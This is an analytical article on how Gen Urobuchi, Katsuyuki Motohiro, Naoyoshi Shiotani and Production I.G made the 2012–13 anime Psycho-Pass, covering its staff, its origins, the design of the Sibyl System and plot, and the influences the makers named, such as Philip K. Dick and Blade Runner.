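# How Gen Urobuchi and Production I.G Made Psycho-Pass

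## The series, its makers and how the project began

*Psycho-Pass* is a Japanese animated television series about police in a future Japan where a network of scanners scores every citizen's likelihood of committing a crime. Its 22 episodes ran on Fuji TV from 12 October 2012 to 22 March 2013. Production I.G animated the series, with Katsuyuki Motohiro as chief director and Naoyoshi Shiotani as director, while Gen Urobuchi planned the story and led the writers. The series is not based on a manga, novel or game, so its makers had to invent its society themselves. In *Psycho-Pass Season One*, a 2014 review of the Blu-ray edition, Chapman calls such original series rare in anime.

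### The premise

The story begins in 2112 in Japan, where a government network called the Sibyl System scans people's minds to determine what they are like and which jobs they should do. The resulting reading is a person's Psycho-Pass, which appears as a colour and as numbers. People in the story treat it as a measure of health, and Nakamura (2017), in a chapter on the series in *Emancipation in postmodernity*, compares it to blood pressure and cholesterol. One of the numbers, the Crime Coefficient, shows how likely the person is to commit a crime. Anyone who scores above 100 is a latent criminal, and the police may act at once, even if that person has done nothing. The system works well for most citizens, as crime has collapsed and everybody has a suitable job. The article *Mindless happiness* adds that this Japan feeds itself, has a tenth of its 21st-century population and keeps the rest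 of the world out with drones along its borders.

The police work in teams of Inspectors and Enforcers. Inspectors have clear readings and give the orders. Enforcers are latent criminals who do the hunting under an Inspector's watch, because when officers think like criminals for too long, their own readings worsen. Both carry the Dominator, a gun that reads its target and fires only when Sibyl permits. In the first episode, a kidnapped woman is so terrified that her own reading passes the limit, and the rules allow the police to kill her. Akane Tsunemori, a new Inspector, turns her Dominator on one of her own Enforcers, Shinya Kogami, to stop him from shooting, and then talks the woman down.

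Kogami was an Inspector until the murder of a colleague sharply raised his Crime Coefficient. He lost his rank and has been looking for the man behind the murder ever since. That man is Shogo Makishima, who plans crimes and finds other people to commit them. Makishima is criminally asymptomatic, which means his reading stays clear whatever he does, so a Dominator will not fire at him. Late in the series, the characters learn that Sibyl is so interested in him because it consists of the brains of criminally asymptomatic people and wants to add his. He refuses and sets out to bring the country down. Akane tries to take him alive, but Kogami kills him and disappears.

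### The makers and their posts

Motohiro came from live-action film and television. He was born in 1965 and worked on commercials, late-night shows, dramas and documentaries before his first feature film in 1996, according to the biography in Ritsumeikan University's *映像表現の現状と未来* (2014), the outline of a lecture on film and video. His best-known work is *Bayside Shakedown*, a police drama with many television and film spin-offs. The second film, released in 2003, earned more at the box office than any previous Japanese live-action film.

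Katsuyuki Motohiro told a convention audience in Seattle that *Psycho-Pass* was his first experience of directing animation (Loveridge, 2013, *Sakura-Con 2013 Directors's Panel with Katsuyuki Motohiro, Naoyoshi Shiotani, and Atsuko Ishizuka*). His own statement is more reliable than some summaries of his career, which describe him as returning to anime after a long break. That mistake may come from his remark in 2012 that he had been wanting to make anime for some time.

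The chief director (English sources also write "executive director") ranks above the director and oversees the whole series. Motohiro told the same audience that his part had been closer to production work, and he described directing in general as coordinating people. Loo's *Psycho-Pass Chief Director* summarises in English an interview that Motohiro and Urobuchi gave to the website of the magazine *Weekly Playboy* for the premiere. Producers had warned that women would not watch unless the series included certain elements, and Urobuchi said that Motohiro protected the creators so that they could make what they wanted.

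Urobuchi is a founding member of Nitroplus, which many people know only for visual novels, computer games made up largely of text and still pictures. He told Kemps (2014), in *Gen Urobuchi*, that Nitroplus also plans stories in many formats under contract for other companies. Before *Psycho-Pass* aired, he had worked on two well-known titles. One was *Puella Magi Madoka Magica* (2011), a twelve-episode series on which he was head writer, according to Sherman (2013) in *Madoka Magica & Fate/Zero's Urobuchi Plans Project for Kids*. In the series, an alien offers to grant a schoolgirl a wish if she agrees to hunt witches, a bargain that The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Puella Magi Madoka Magica* describes as Faustian. The other was *Fate/Zero*, a novel that became an anime, also in 2011.

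Urobuchi was in charge of series composition on *Psycho-Pass*, a job that involves planning the story across all the episodes and leading the scriptwriters. The scriptwriters were Makoto Fukami, Aya Takaha and Urobuchi himself. Takaha is credited only for the twelfth episode, which may be why The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *Psycho-Pass* lists just Urobuchi and Fukami as writers.

Shiotani joined Production I.G straight from animation school. Loveridge's *Sakura-Con to Host Psycho-Pass Helmers Katsuyuki Motohiro, Naoyoshi Shiotani* lists *Ghost in the Shell: Stand Alone Complex* among the series he worked on as an animator. His first work as a director, *Tokyo Marble Chocolate* (2007), gave little hint of *Psycho-Pass*. It is a romance told twice, from two points of view, and it features a miniature donkey. In *Naoyoshi Shiotani Interview*, Osmond (2016) thinks that Shiotani's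 first feature film, *Blood-C: The Last Dark*, was better training for *Psycho-Pass* because it mixes monsters with a realistic city and a technological thriller. Shiotani told Otaku News in 2016 that he probably could not have done justice to a crime story in his twenties.

As director, he ran the storyboarding, design and animation at the studio. Osmond reports that the director has no patience with the idea of directors as lone visionaries. He stresses talking to his team and to the producer who has to sell the result, and he thinks a director who runs wild is ignoring the people who bought the idea. That attitude probably mattered on this series, where he worked under a film director and alongside a celebrated writer.

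Production I.G was already known internationally when Shiotani arrived for *Ghost in the Shell*, Mamoru Oshii's 1995 film about a police unit in a future of cyborgs and networked minds. Shiotani remembers that soon after he joined, Quentin Tarantino rang the studio's bell, wanting an animated sequence for *Kill Bill: Volume 1*. The staff mistook him for a foreign fan.

The credits name three producers: Wakana Okamura, Kenji Tobori and George (Jōji) Wada. Wada moved from the network company Cisco to Production I.G in 2005, according to Keio University's *Mr. George Wada* (2014). In 2012, the year *Psycho-Pass* began, he co-founded Wit Studio. Discussing his job on a later series in *George Wada, Producer of Attack on Titan* (Loveridge, 2013), he said that a producer's main task is to make the staff's working environment easier.

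### The committee and the slot

Japanese animated series usually belong to a production committee, a group of companies that share the cost and the ownership. The one for *Psycho-Pass* had seven members: Fuji Television, Toho, Production I.G, Sony Music Entertainment, Kyoraku Industrial Holdings, Dentsu and Nitroplus. Fuji broadcast the series, Toho sold the discs and Sony Music released the soundtrack. Production I.G, the studio, and Nitroplus, the writer's company, also owned part of the series, which a studio working purely for hire would not have done.

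Fuji TV showed the series in Noitamina, its late-night slot for animation aimed beyond the usual anime audience. Shiotani partly credited the slot for the project's ambition. Otaku USA Magazine's *Noitamina Interviews Psycho-Pass Director* (2014) translates his account of the team's thinking as "If we don't do something unique, what's the point?" He said Motohiro's background in live action and Urobuchi's experience set the series apart. Among earlier Noitamina programmes, he especially admired *Eden of the East* and *Tokyo Magnitude 8.0* because both were original stories, not adaptations of manga or novels.

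Motohiro had made dramas for Fuji TV, but in their accounts of how the project began, the makers do not say that the broadcaster brought him in.

### How the project began

Shiotani explained why the team made the series in Otaku News' *An interview with Psycho-Pass Director Naoyoshi Shiotani* (2016). When he was younger, there were works like *Ghost in the Shell*, which dealt with hard issues and which nobody could just sit back and watch. By the time the team started on *Psycho-Pass*, he said, Japan had nothing like that, so they wanted to make something like it again. He said they started "4, 5, probably 6 years ago", which is between 2010 and 2012, counting back from October 2016.

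In the stronger version of this story that has become standard, Production I.G set out to make a successor to Oshii's work on *Ghost in the Shell* and *Patlabor*, an earlier police series, and hired Motohiro and Shiotani to do it. This version comes from Chapman's paraphrase of a Blu-ray interview with the producers. The gist is believable because the producers were in a position to know and it fits what Shiotani said two years later. But "successor" is a reviewer's summary and shouldn't be taken as the studio's stated brief.

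The anime historian Jonathan Clements has suggested a more commercial reason. Writing in 2016, he pointed out that the rights to *Ghost in the Shell* had become more tangled with every new version, and that the original manga dated from the 1980s. Production I.G had put fresh ideas into that franchise for years, and someone, he wrote, "must have surely asked" why the studio did not invent its own. His wording shows that this is a guess. He also mentions the Hollywood remake with Scarlett Johansson, which was still on its way when he wrote and so came too late to explain a decision made around 2011. Production I.G did end up with a share in *Psycho-Pass* through the committee, which gives the guess some support.

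Urobuchi's recruitment is better documented, because Motohiro described it himself in the 2012 interview that Loo summarises. He wanted to make an anime and needed a "charismatic" scriptwriter. He watched *Madoka Magica* because people around him were saying it had surpassed *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, the landmark 1995 television anime. He was amazed that someone could write such a thing, and after reading Urobuchi's novels and other writings, he was convinced that this way of thinking would make fascinating work on screen. He made the offer around the time *Madoka Magica* was airing, from January to April 2011. At their first meeting, he also invited Urobuchi to try live action.

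Motohiro describes this as his own search. In Chapman's version, the studio hires the two directors, and the team concentrates on building an impressive setting before looking for a writer to supply the story and characters. The accounts differ mostly in viewpoint, since the studio could well have hired a man who already wanted to make an anime, and Motohiro joins before Urobuchi in both. However, they leave unclear how much of the series' world existed when Urobuchi arrived.

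Shiotani told Otaku News that the team first planned to show a Japan struggling to rebuild after a disaster. The Great East Japan Earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, "as we were working on it", and the idea then seemed too real to continue. The team moved the setting to Japan a hundred years in the future. Shiotani called the change considerable, but not a complete reversal, and did not say which parts of the original plan survived.

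Shiotani did not say whether Urobuchi had joined by then, and the other accounts do not make this clear. The earthquake happened during the months in which Motohiro places his offer, so Urobuchi could have joined just before it or some weeks after. If Chapman is right that the setting came before the writer, the post-disaster Japan may well have been the directors' and producers' idea, but the review does not mention that version. Urobuchi therefore cannot safely be credited with the abandoned plan or the decision to drop it.

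A year later, in late March 2012, Fuji TV announced the series at a Noitamina press conference. The first full promotional video followed in August. In *Noitamina's 1st Psycho-Pass Promo Previews Staff, Cast*, Loo (2012) reported that the video confirmed that Akira Amano, another contributor from outside the studio and author of the manga *Reborn!*, had drawn the original character designs.

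## How the Sibyl society and its story were written

### A society that control makes happy

In a 2012 interview that Nakamura translates, Urobuchi said *Psycho-Pass* was about a world where control saves people and makes them happy, not a critique of a controlled society. He added that such a world also creates distortions, which is where old-style detectives come in. In another interview that year, Motohiro similarly said that numbers rule people's lives completely but that the control is "not stressful but rather utopian". He called the series a detective story set in that society.

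Motohiro also likened this future Japan to a combination of Google and Disneyland. The comparison comes from a book that the production committee published in 2013, so he may have been describing the finished series rather than the original plan. The comparison fits the scenes of daily life that Nakamura describes. Akane starts her day with Candy, a holographic assistant shaped like a fluffy pink jellyfish. Candy tells her what colour her mind is that morning, counts the previous day's calories, forecasts the city's stress like the weather and recommends a supplement. Police officers appear as cute holograms when they question people in the street, to avoid frightening them.

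Fukami, the co-writer, still described the aim this way seven years later. In an online programme from December 2019, reported in *Psycho-Pass Writer, AI Researcher Discuss Fact vs. Fiction of Sibyl System* (Morrissy, 2020), he said that Urobuchi had intended more than "a mere dystopia" and that the series was meant as an earnest look at how such technology would affect every part of life.

Urobuchi's later remarks are harsher. *Mindless happiness* quotes a 2014 interview in *SF Magazine* in which he said that indirect thought control was everywhere in the series, and that he had created a "world where peace is kept by not making people think". Clements quotes him as saying that intelligent people do not fit into this society. It does not believe that knowledge makes people happy, so those who devote themselves to knowledge become criminals or drop out of their careers. Urobuchi still calls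 it a utopia, but one where people become happy by "putting a lid on knowledge". Clements's article is mainly about the 2015 film and does not say when Urobuchi said this.

The episodes support what he said about knowledge. *Mindless happiness* notes that the government has banned the study of history and that Sibyl has abolished the universities. Joji Saiga, who teaches Akane criminal profiling, is a former academic who withdrew to the mountains when the universities closed. The Enforcer Yayoi Kunizuka was a Sibyl-approved musician until she became so absorbed in music that her Psycho-Pass reading worsened and the authorities locked her up.

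These statements are compatible if people in this society give up thinking in exchange for happiness. The 2012 remarks emphasize the happiness, and the later ones what people give up for it. It is harder to accept that a story full of thought control is not a critique of a controlled society, and both Nakamura and *Mindless happiness* read the series as a critical work. Urobuchi may have meant only that he did not want to start by assuming that control makes people miserable. In his version, control works and most people like it, but it causes the harm as well as the benefits.

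Urobuchi told Kemps in 2014 that "fear" in the world was one of the most important themes he wanted to convey, which is hard to reconcile with Motohiro's earlier statement that the control was not stressful. Urobuchi did not explain who was afraid, or of what. He brought up the theme to explain why Makishima felt out of place, and he thought Makishima could find happiness and freedom in our own world.

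One possible explanation is that fear is itself dangerous in this society, because it worsens a person's reading. The kidnapped woman in the first episode is almost killed because she is frightened. Citizens may feel calm, but they need constant check-ups, counselling and medication to stay that way. Nakamura also observes that the series shows places without scanners as dangerous rather than free. This interpretation would make the theme consistent with Motohiro's description, but Urobuchi's remark is too short to confirm it.

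### Finding room for crime

Shiotani told Otaku News that the biggest challenge was that a police story needs crime, but Sibyl prevents it. Nobody can walk the streets while thinking bad thoughts, so the team had to work out how a criminal could hide them. He said they spent a lot of time looking for loopholes. The plot summaries in TVmaze's unofficial *Psycho-Pass – Episode Guide* show at least three loopholes.

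The simplest was to set the crime somewhere the scanners do not reach. In episode 3, the police investigate a dismembered body at a drone factory that has no connection to the network. The manager insists that the death was an accident. Without Sibyl the team cannot identify a killer, but they notice that workers are bullying a colleague. The Enforcers then devise a plan that succeeds, though it terrifies Akane. Nakamura lists other crime scenes outside the network, including ruined districts, an abandoned boiler room at a school and a disused subway line.

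Going offline also disarms the police, because a Dominator needs a connection to Sibyl. The writers use this in episodes 10 and 11, when Makishima and a wealthy cyborg named Toyohisa Senguji lure Kogami into the disused subway so that Senguji can hunt him. Kogami has to assemble a working transmitter before his colleagues can find him and a drone can bring him a Dominator. These cases give Urobuchi's old-style detectives a role, since officers without a reading must rely on observation, motive and profiling.

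But a hidden location only explains crimes at the edges of society, because a murderer who commutes to a ruined building still has to pass the scanners on the way. The second loophole, Makishima himself, solves this problem. In episode 11, Akane finds that her Dominator is useless against him. He offers her Senguji's shotgun, but she cannot bring herself to kill him with it, and he murders her friend Yuki in front of her.

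Makishima also works with other criminals, including Masatake Mido, who kills people and takes over their online avatars, and Rikako Oryo, a schoolgirl who turns her victims' bodies into art. By episode 6 the police suspect that a mastermind is giving people both the means and the motivation to kill. Connecting most of the cases in the first half through one man whom the scanners cannot read was an efficient way to structure the story. It also gives Kogami a personal reason to pursue them all.

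The helmets in episode 14 give ordinary people Makishima's advantage. A man wearing one kills a pharmacy's staff and then beats a woman to death with a hammer in front of a crowd and a scanner. Kogami works out that the helmet copies the low Crime Coefficients of bystanders. In episode 15, Makishima's group gives helmets to more criminals, and frightened citizens take violent revenge in the name of self-defence. The riots draw the police away from Nona Tower, the ministry building that houses Sibyl. In episode 18, Kogami borrows a helmet when he leaves the police to hunt Makishima outside the law.

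The three devices gradually move crime out of the ruins and into the open street. They also prepare for the revelation about Sibyl. In episode 13, the police chief, Joshu Kasei, tells Inspector Nobuchika Ginoza that Makishima is not unique. Kozaburo Toma, the culprit in the case that ruined Kogami's career, was also criminally asymptomatic. In episode 16, the Enforcer Shusei Kagari discovers what is in the basement of Nona Tower, and Kasei, who turns out to be a cyborg, fires on him. In episode 17, Toma, whose brain is now part of Sibyl, speaks through Kasei's body and invites Makishima to join. Sibyl tells Akane the truth in episode 20.

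The writers made the system's worst flaw its foundation by having people whom nobody could judge pass judgment on everybody else. Sibyl has survived such an obvious weakness because it recruits the exceptions it finds. It wants to recruit Makishima too, which puts Akane's orders in conflict with Kogami's revenge.

The revelation works somewhat against the makers' stated aim. If murderers like Toma help to run Sibyl, a viewer can condemn it for that alone, without deciding whether happiness is worth the control. The scripts partly avoid this because the revelation does not undo Sibyl's achievements. Crime was still rare before the helmets, and most citizens were still content. In the last episode Akane, who by then knows the truth, still concedes that society cannot hold together without the system. Kasei makes a colder version of the argument in episode 13, when she tells Ginoza that people's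 trust in the system matters more than whether it works perfectly.

The strict rules also made the story harder to write. Discussing the sequels in the Noitamina interview translated by Otaku USA Magazine, Shiotani said that whenever the team thought it had solved one story problem, more appeared. He called this the show's inflexibility and said that consistency was one of the big challenges of original science fiction.

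### The three leads

The staff wanted Akane to be the most relatable character and to question the setting from the audience's point of view. The first episode takes place on her first day at work, so her colleagues have a natural reason to explain Enforcers and Dominators to her. The staff also had a main objective of showing her change from an innocent newcomer into a mature and haunted person.

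Akane's unusually clear reading also meant that the writers could let her discover the truth about Sibyl and remain an Inspector. Her friends envy her as a natural "mental beauty", the way people might envy somebody who stays slim without trying. In episode 13, she relives Yuki's murder so that the police can extract a picture of Makishima from her memory, and her reading does not reach a dangerous level. Ginoza's reading deteriorates under the pressure of the case, and he ends the series as an Enforcer.

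Shiotani told Otaku News that Kogami and Makishima think the same way but have made different choices. He compared them to somebody who sees a pound coin on the floor and could either hand it in or keep it. Choosing one or the other does not make you a different person, he said, and the two men represent two possibilities. He said this was why one is white and the other black, and why even their names are opposites. He explained that Shogo refers to the time between midday and sunset, and Shinya to the time between midnight and sunrise. The names sound like the Japanese words for noon (*shōgo*) and the dead of night (*shin'ya*), but they are written with different kanji from those words.

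Both men refuse to let Sibyl decide for them. Shiotani compared the citizens' reliance on the system to fortune-telling, since they consult it even about what to eat. The criminals object and believe that people should think for themselves, which makes them in a way "more human" than the police who hunt them. Shiotani said he liked Makishima and had divided humanity among the characters. His sympathy for a man who cuts a young woman's throat is striking, but it agrees with Urobuchi's view that Makishima's unease comes from the world around him.

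Makishima gives the reasoning in his speeches. In episode 11, he tells Akane that he wants to see the radiance of people's souls, and he doubts that people have any value if they follow Sibyl without consulting their own will. Kogami is almost as critical. In episode 17, he tells Akane that a safe and perfect society is an illusion, and that people ignore the dangers around them to stay sane. *Mindless happiness* cites the critic Ryota Fujitsu, who observes that Kogami's hunt for a man the law does not count as a criminal shows exactly the free will Makishima has been hoping to find. Fujitsu also sees a contradiction in Makishima, who attacks Sibyl's control over people while controlling the people he incites to murder.

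Kemps asked Urobuchi whether he saw himself more in pure-hearted characters, such as Akane, or in darker ones. He joked that he sometimes wants to destroy characters when he sees a "spirit of justice" in them. He then said that good and evil need to be on "even ground" so that either could win. He was speaking about his work in general, but *Psycho-Pass* follows this principle fairly closely. Makishima wins the confrontation in episode 11, loses to Akane in episode 16 and escapes in the next episode. In episode 21 he kills Tomomi Masaoka, an Enforcer and former detective, who dies saving his son, Ginoza.

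None of the three wins outright, since Makishima dies, Kogami becomes a fugitive and Sibyl remains in power. Akane tells Sibyl that people are always trying to build a better society and that someone will one day switch the system off. *Mindless happiness* argues that both men have to disappear because each acts alone, whereas Akane stays inside the system and hopes that people will change it together. Her position also fits what Urobuchi said in 2012, because she takes the benefits of control seriously but does not accept that it should last.

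### Who wrote what

According to Morrissy, Fukami credits Urobuchi with creating the concept behind the series. Fujitsu's history of the project, as *Mindless happiness* summarises it, gives this some support. In that account, Motohiro and Shiotani had been developing a series about futuristic police robots since 2009, and Urobuchi joined in 2011 to write a futuristic police anime. If that is right, he may well have brought the idea of scoring minds to the project, since a series about police robots would not obviously need it. The summary does not explain how the robot series relates to the post-disaster Japan that Shiotani remembered, so the order of events is uncertain.

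Although series composition was his job, Urobuchi apparently left much of the story open. Shiotani told Osmond that Urobuchi knows the start and the goal but doesn't plan the middle, and that his route depends on his mood. Shiotani was playfully contrasting him with Tow Ubukata, a writer on the sequel, who maps out everything; he likened Urobuchi to whisky and Ubukata to sake. He was describing Urobuchi's general habits, not any particular script.

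The finished series is consistent with that method. It opens with Akane's first day as an Inspector and closes with another young Inspector arriving, after Akane has become the experienced one, a symmetry that looks planned. The middle has room for detours, such as episode 12, which leaves the main plot to show how Yayoi became an Enforcer three years earlier. This doesn't prove that Urobuchi worked that way, because a writer with a detailed outline could have produced the same structure.

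The credits show little about who wrote which scenes. The entry *PSYCHO PASS* in the Chinese fan encyclopedia Moegirlpedia lists Urobuchi and Fukami as co-writers of every episode except Takaha's. In these interviews, Urobuchi, Shiotani and Fukami don't explain who thought of making Sibyl out of brains or how the three writers divided the writing.

Takaha seems to have specialised in the series' backstory. Moegirlpedia also lists a novel by Takaha, published in April 2013, about the case that cost Kogami his rank. It is set in 2109, three years before the series begins, and centres on Kogami's murdered colleague, Mitsuru Sasayama, who also appears in episode 12. Fukami wrote the two-volume novelization of the main story.

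## The films and books the makers named as influences

Four of the makers named works that influenced *Psycho-Pass*, and Shiotani named far more than the other three. Shiotani gave his earliest list in Seattle, eight days after the last episode, and Loveridge records it in *Directors's Panel with Katsuyuki Motohiro, Naoyoshi Shiotani, and Atsuko Ishizuka*.

| Work | Named by | When and where | Reported by |
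|---|---|---|---|
| The fiction of Philip K. Dick | Urobuchi | 2012, Japanese interview | Nakamura |
| *Minority Report*, *Gattaca* | Shiotani | March 2013, Seattle; December 2015, Hyper Japan festival; October 2016, London | Loveridge; Osmond; Otaku News |
| *Blade Runner*, *Brazil* | Shiotani | March 2013, Seattle; October 2016, London | Loveridge; Otaku News |
| *Mobile Suit Gundam* | Motohiro | March 2013, Seattle | Loveridge |
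| *Patlabor* | Motohiro, then Shiotani | March 2013, Seattle; October 2016, London | Loveridge; Otaku News |
| *L.A. Confidential* | Wada | July 2013, Los Angeles | Loveridge |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the Joker of *The Dark Knight* | Shiotani | December 2015, Hyper Japan festival (published January 2016) | Osmond |
| *Ghost in the Shell*, *The Fifth Element*, *Seven*, the Millennium trilogy | Shiotani | October 2016, London | Otaku News |

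### Philip K. Dick and *Minority Report*

Urobuchi, who planned the story, made the oldest of these remarks. According to Nakamura, he said in 2012 that he wanted to create the world of Philip K. Dick, the American science fiction writer, in anime. She paraphrases him and names no particular book. Some later accounts make the stronger claim that Urobuchi insisted on a dystopia in Dick's manner before work began.

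Shiotani's lists include *Minority Report* and *Blade Runner*, both adapted from Dick. He told the Seattle audience that he had wanted to capture a detective drama and that the series drew a lot on *Minority Report*. He named the film again in both later interviews. Dick is the best-supported influence because Urobuchi and Shiotani each pointed to him.

In Dick's 1956 story "The Minority Report", as *Mindless happiness* summarises it, three clairvoyant mutants see future crimes in visions, and a police unit called Precrime catches the culprits before they act. Steven Spielberg's 2002 film keeps the three seers but limits their visions to murder. The officers learn the names of the killer and the victim and have to work out where the killing will happen. In both versions, the police accuse someone of a specific future act.

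Sibyl scores a person's present state of mind and does not predict acts, so its result includes no victim, date or place. In a paper on psychiatric disability in the series, Sanchez quotes text from the end credits that describes the Psycho-Pass as "measured numbers used to judge people's souls".

Much of the plot depends on this difference. Precrime would ignore the kidnapped woman in the first episode because she is not about to murder anybody. It would easily catch Makishima, because a seer who witnesses a murder in advance doesn't need to know how the murderer feels about it. Makishima can only get away with his crimes in a society that judges people by their state of mind.

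Sibyl's prisoners are treated as patients because a score can also fall. Doctors would have nothing to treat if the system relied on visions of murders instead. Nakamura describes the padded cell where Yayoi Kunizuka, a former musician, lives before she becomes an Enforcer. Screens display her latest reading, and if it worsens, the room releases a sedating gas and she has to take more medication.

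The two systems also go wrong in different ways. Dick's title refers to a report from one seer who disagrees with the other two, so he raises doubt about whether the predicted murder will happen. Nobody can test Sibyl that way, because it doesn't predict particular events. This may be why the show's writers instead criticize it by questioning who is doing the judging.

When Shiotani named the film, he did not mention that both systems also depend on people with abnormal minds, whom the authorities keep inside the machinery. Dick's police know about their seers, but Sibyl hides its brains even from the officers who carry its guns. The writers could have taken the idea from Dick and made it a secret, or they could have arrived at it while looking for a weakness in their own system.

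*Gattaca* (1997) is the only other title on all three of Shiotani's lists, and he never explained how it influenced the series. The film's society assigns careers by genes, and its hero gets past the tests by passing off another man's blood as his own. Sibyl also assigns careers by measurement, and the helmets in episode 14 let criminals pass the scanners on other people's readings. The team plausibly borrowed both ideas from the film, but no maker has confirmed this.

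### *Blade Runner*, *L.A. Confidential* and the detective drama

Ridley Scott's *Blade Runner* (1982) follows a detective who hunts artificial humans through a dark, rainy Los Angeles. Shiotani joked in Seattle that someone might ask whether *Psycho-Pass* was "the exact same thing". He said the team wanted to go back to the feel of a 1980s detective drama rather than push everything a hundred years into the future. He didn't think most Hollywood films went back to that feel as much, "like Blade Runner".

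In Loveridge's English transcript, that last remark can mean two opposite things. *Blade Runner* may be the rare Hollywood film that has this feel, or it may be an example of the films that lack it. The second meaning is slightly more likely, because the speaker had just admitted how close the two works were and seems to have been explaining how they differ. The detective drama would then be something the team added to *Blade Runner* rather than took from it. He didn't say which dramas he meant, and they could as easily be Japanese as American. His wish fits Urobuchi's plan to bring old-style detectives into a society that no longer needs them.

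Nakamura finds the opening of the first episode very reminiscent of *Blade Runner* and the *Ghost in the Shell* series. A helicopter approaches a glittering city and the camera zooms in. Low-angle shots make giant screens showing geisha girls look even larger, and the highways and skyscrapers appear from above. One of the best-known shots in *Blade Runner* also shows a geisha on a giant screen.

*Mindless happiness* compares the same opening with Oshii's *Ghost in the Shell* alone. Both begin with tall buildings at night and police forces on the move, then close in on the main character, Kogami in *Psycho-Pass* and Major Motoko Kusanagi, standing on top of a tower, in Oshii's film. The two comparisons are hard to separate because Oshii's film may owe its look to *Blade Runner* or to William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), as the critic Susan Napier, cited by Nakamura, suggests. A Production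 I.G team could have picked up parts of *Blade Runner* from its own studio's work without going back to Scott's film.

Nakamura traces the common style further back, to film noir, the American thrillers of the 1940s and 1950s that used deep shadows and tilted camera angles to create dread. In the first episode, the police chase their suspect through a ruined district on a rainy night. Darkness hides much of their faces, lights flicker inside the building, and shots of bright neon signs break up the dark scenes. She also notes that one study of film noir extends to *L.A. Confidential* (1997), the film Wada named.

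Wada told Loveridge that the "overall theme and idea" of *Psycho-Pass* came from *L.A. Confidential* and many other Western films, but he did not say what the theme was. The two plots have something in common. In *L.A. Confidential*, Los Angeles policemen with clashing methods investigate a massacre and find that their own captain is behind it. In *Psycho-Pass*, Kogami and Akane follow a murder case that leads to the head of their own force. However, Loveridge had asked whether Wada was drawn to shows that Western audiences liked, which may have prompted him to name Western films. Shiotani did not include *L.A. Confidential* in any of his own lists of influences, including the long one from 2016.

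The two crime titles that Shiotani added in 2016, neither of them science fiction, suggest a similar influence to Wada's choice. *Seven* (1995) is about a murderer who arranges his victims to make a moral point, which recalls Rikako Oryo's displays of bodies. The Millennium trilogy, which he listed among live-action works rather than novels, begins with a journalist and a hacker looking into old murders. Shiotani gave no reasons for choosing either, or for choosing *Brazil* and *The Fifth Element*.

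### *Ghost in the Shell*, *Patlabor* and *Gundam*

Shiotani listed *Ghost in the Shell* and *Patlabor* first among his influences in 2016. He knew of Production I.G through both before he applied for a job there. The influence of *Ghost in the Shell* is unsurprising, since the studio wanted a successor to it.

He also emphasised how *Psycho-Pass* differed from *Ghost in the Shell*. In Osmond's paraphrase, *Ghost in the Shell* has virtual realities and digital spaces, whereas people and technology in *Psycho-Pass* meet physically, often with a lot of gore. An obvious example is the Dominator, which Nakamura describes as having one setting that paralyses the target and two that kill, with different degrees of visible violence. Sibyl uses scanners and data but turns out to consist of human tissue.

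The contrast is one of emphasis, because the series does have digital spaces. Masatake Mido's case, which involves stolen avatars, would suit *Ghost in the Shell* quite well. But the investigation ends in a hotel room, where Mido hacks the decorative holograms and the walls, floor and furniture twist around the police while he tries to escape.

Motohiro said that he and his colleagues had loved *Gundam* and *Patlabor* as boys for their high-tension drama between men, and that they wanted the same excitement. He gave this as his reason for asking the staff to avoid moe, the appeal to affection for cute characters. He didn't mention the robots that both series are famous for. The long duel between Kogami and Makishima is the clearest example of the drama he wanted.

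### Makishima and the Joker

Shiotani told Osmond that antagonists like Makishima came from the Joker, played by Heath Ledger in the 2008 Batman film *The Dark Knight*. He described the Joker as weird and removed from everyone else in that world, but said that if you listen to him, "you kind of think: 'He's actually not wrong.'"

Shiotani borrowed the Joker's role in the story but little of his manner. Makishima is calm and well read, while Ledger's character is filthy and wild. Both are distant from everybody else and make an argument that the audience can't easily dismiss. The writers built Makishima's distance into the plot by having the scanners fail to register him as a criminal. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that Kogami wonders whether this rejection drives Makishima more than any grand principle does. The same entry calls Makishima's arguments for destroying Sibyl sound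 and his methods despicable, which is very close to the reaction Shiotani described.

Shiotani, the director, named the Joker as an influence, though some summaries attribute the statement to Urobuchi. Urobuchi named no film or book when Kemps asked him about Makishima in 2014, and the two men may have had different models in mind for the character. Shiotani was asked about the show's charismatic killers in general, so the Joker may have influenced others besides Makishima.

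### Orwell and the authors named in the series

In the same interview, Shiotani acknowledged the influence of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), about a state that constantly watches its citizens. Both works depict surveillance that reaches into private life, but Orwell's citizens live in fear and shortage, while the makers saw Sibyl's Japan as a kind of utopia.

On that point, *Mindless happiness* offers a closer match in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where the state engineers people before birth for their place in a stable society. It also compares the series to Koushun Takami's novel *Battle Royale*, in which a government keeps order by making schoolchildren kill each other. These comparisons are a scholar's, and neither book appears in the makers' lists of influences.

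The series itself is earlier evidence than most of the interviews. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists writers mentioned in it, including Orwell, Dick, Gibson, Plato, Pascal, Rousseau, Swift, Proust, Kierkegaard, Max Weber and Foucault. The entry finds this display of learning perhaps overeager. But the names were in the episodes by March 2013, so the staff had Orwell in mind almost three years before Shiotani mentioned him to Osmond. The mention of Dick likewise supports Urobuchi's remark about him.

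An author's name in the dialogue is weaker evidence of influence than a statement from the makers. It shows that the writers knew of the author and wanted viewers to make the connection, but a mention of Proust is no reason to think he shaped the Sibyl System. *Totalitarian Algorithms and Algorithmic Totalitarianism* (Hamrouni, 2024), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Szeged, compares *Nineteen Eighty-Four* with *Psycho-Pass*. Such a comparison can show how much the two works have in common, but showing influence would require evidence of what the staff read.

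### Where the word "cyberpunk" comes from

Cyberpunk is science fiction that sets advanced technology in a harsh or decaying urban society, and Gibson's *Neuromancer* is its best-known novel. One American reviewer called *Psycho-Pass* a cyberpunk mystery in January 2013, halfway through its run. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction also uses the term, and *Mindless happiness* places the series in a line of dystopias, "often cyberpunk", from *Blade Runner* to *Ghost in the Shell*.

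Urobuchi, Motohiro, Shiotani and Wada did not use the word in the interviews in the table, or in the others that Kemps, Loo and Otaku USA Magazine reported. Motohiro spoke of a detective story. Shiotani said "detective drama" in 2013 and "police story" in 2016, and in between talked about the difficulties of original science fiction. Urobuchi told Kemps he would still like to try steampunk, a genre that imagines advanced machines in an age of steam. The American distributor marketed the series as a "hardboiled, sci-fi thriller" on the Blu-ray edition that Chapman reviewed.

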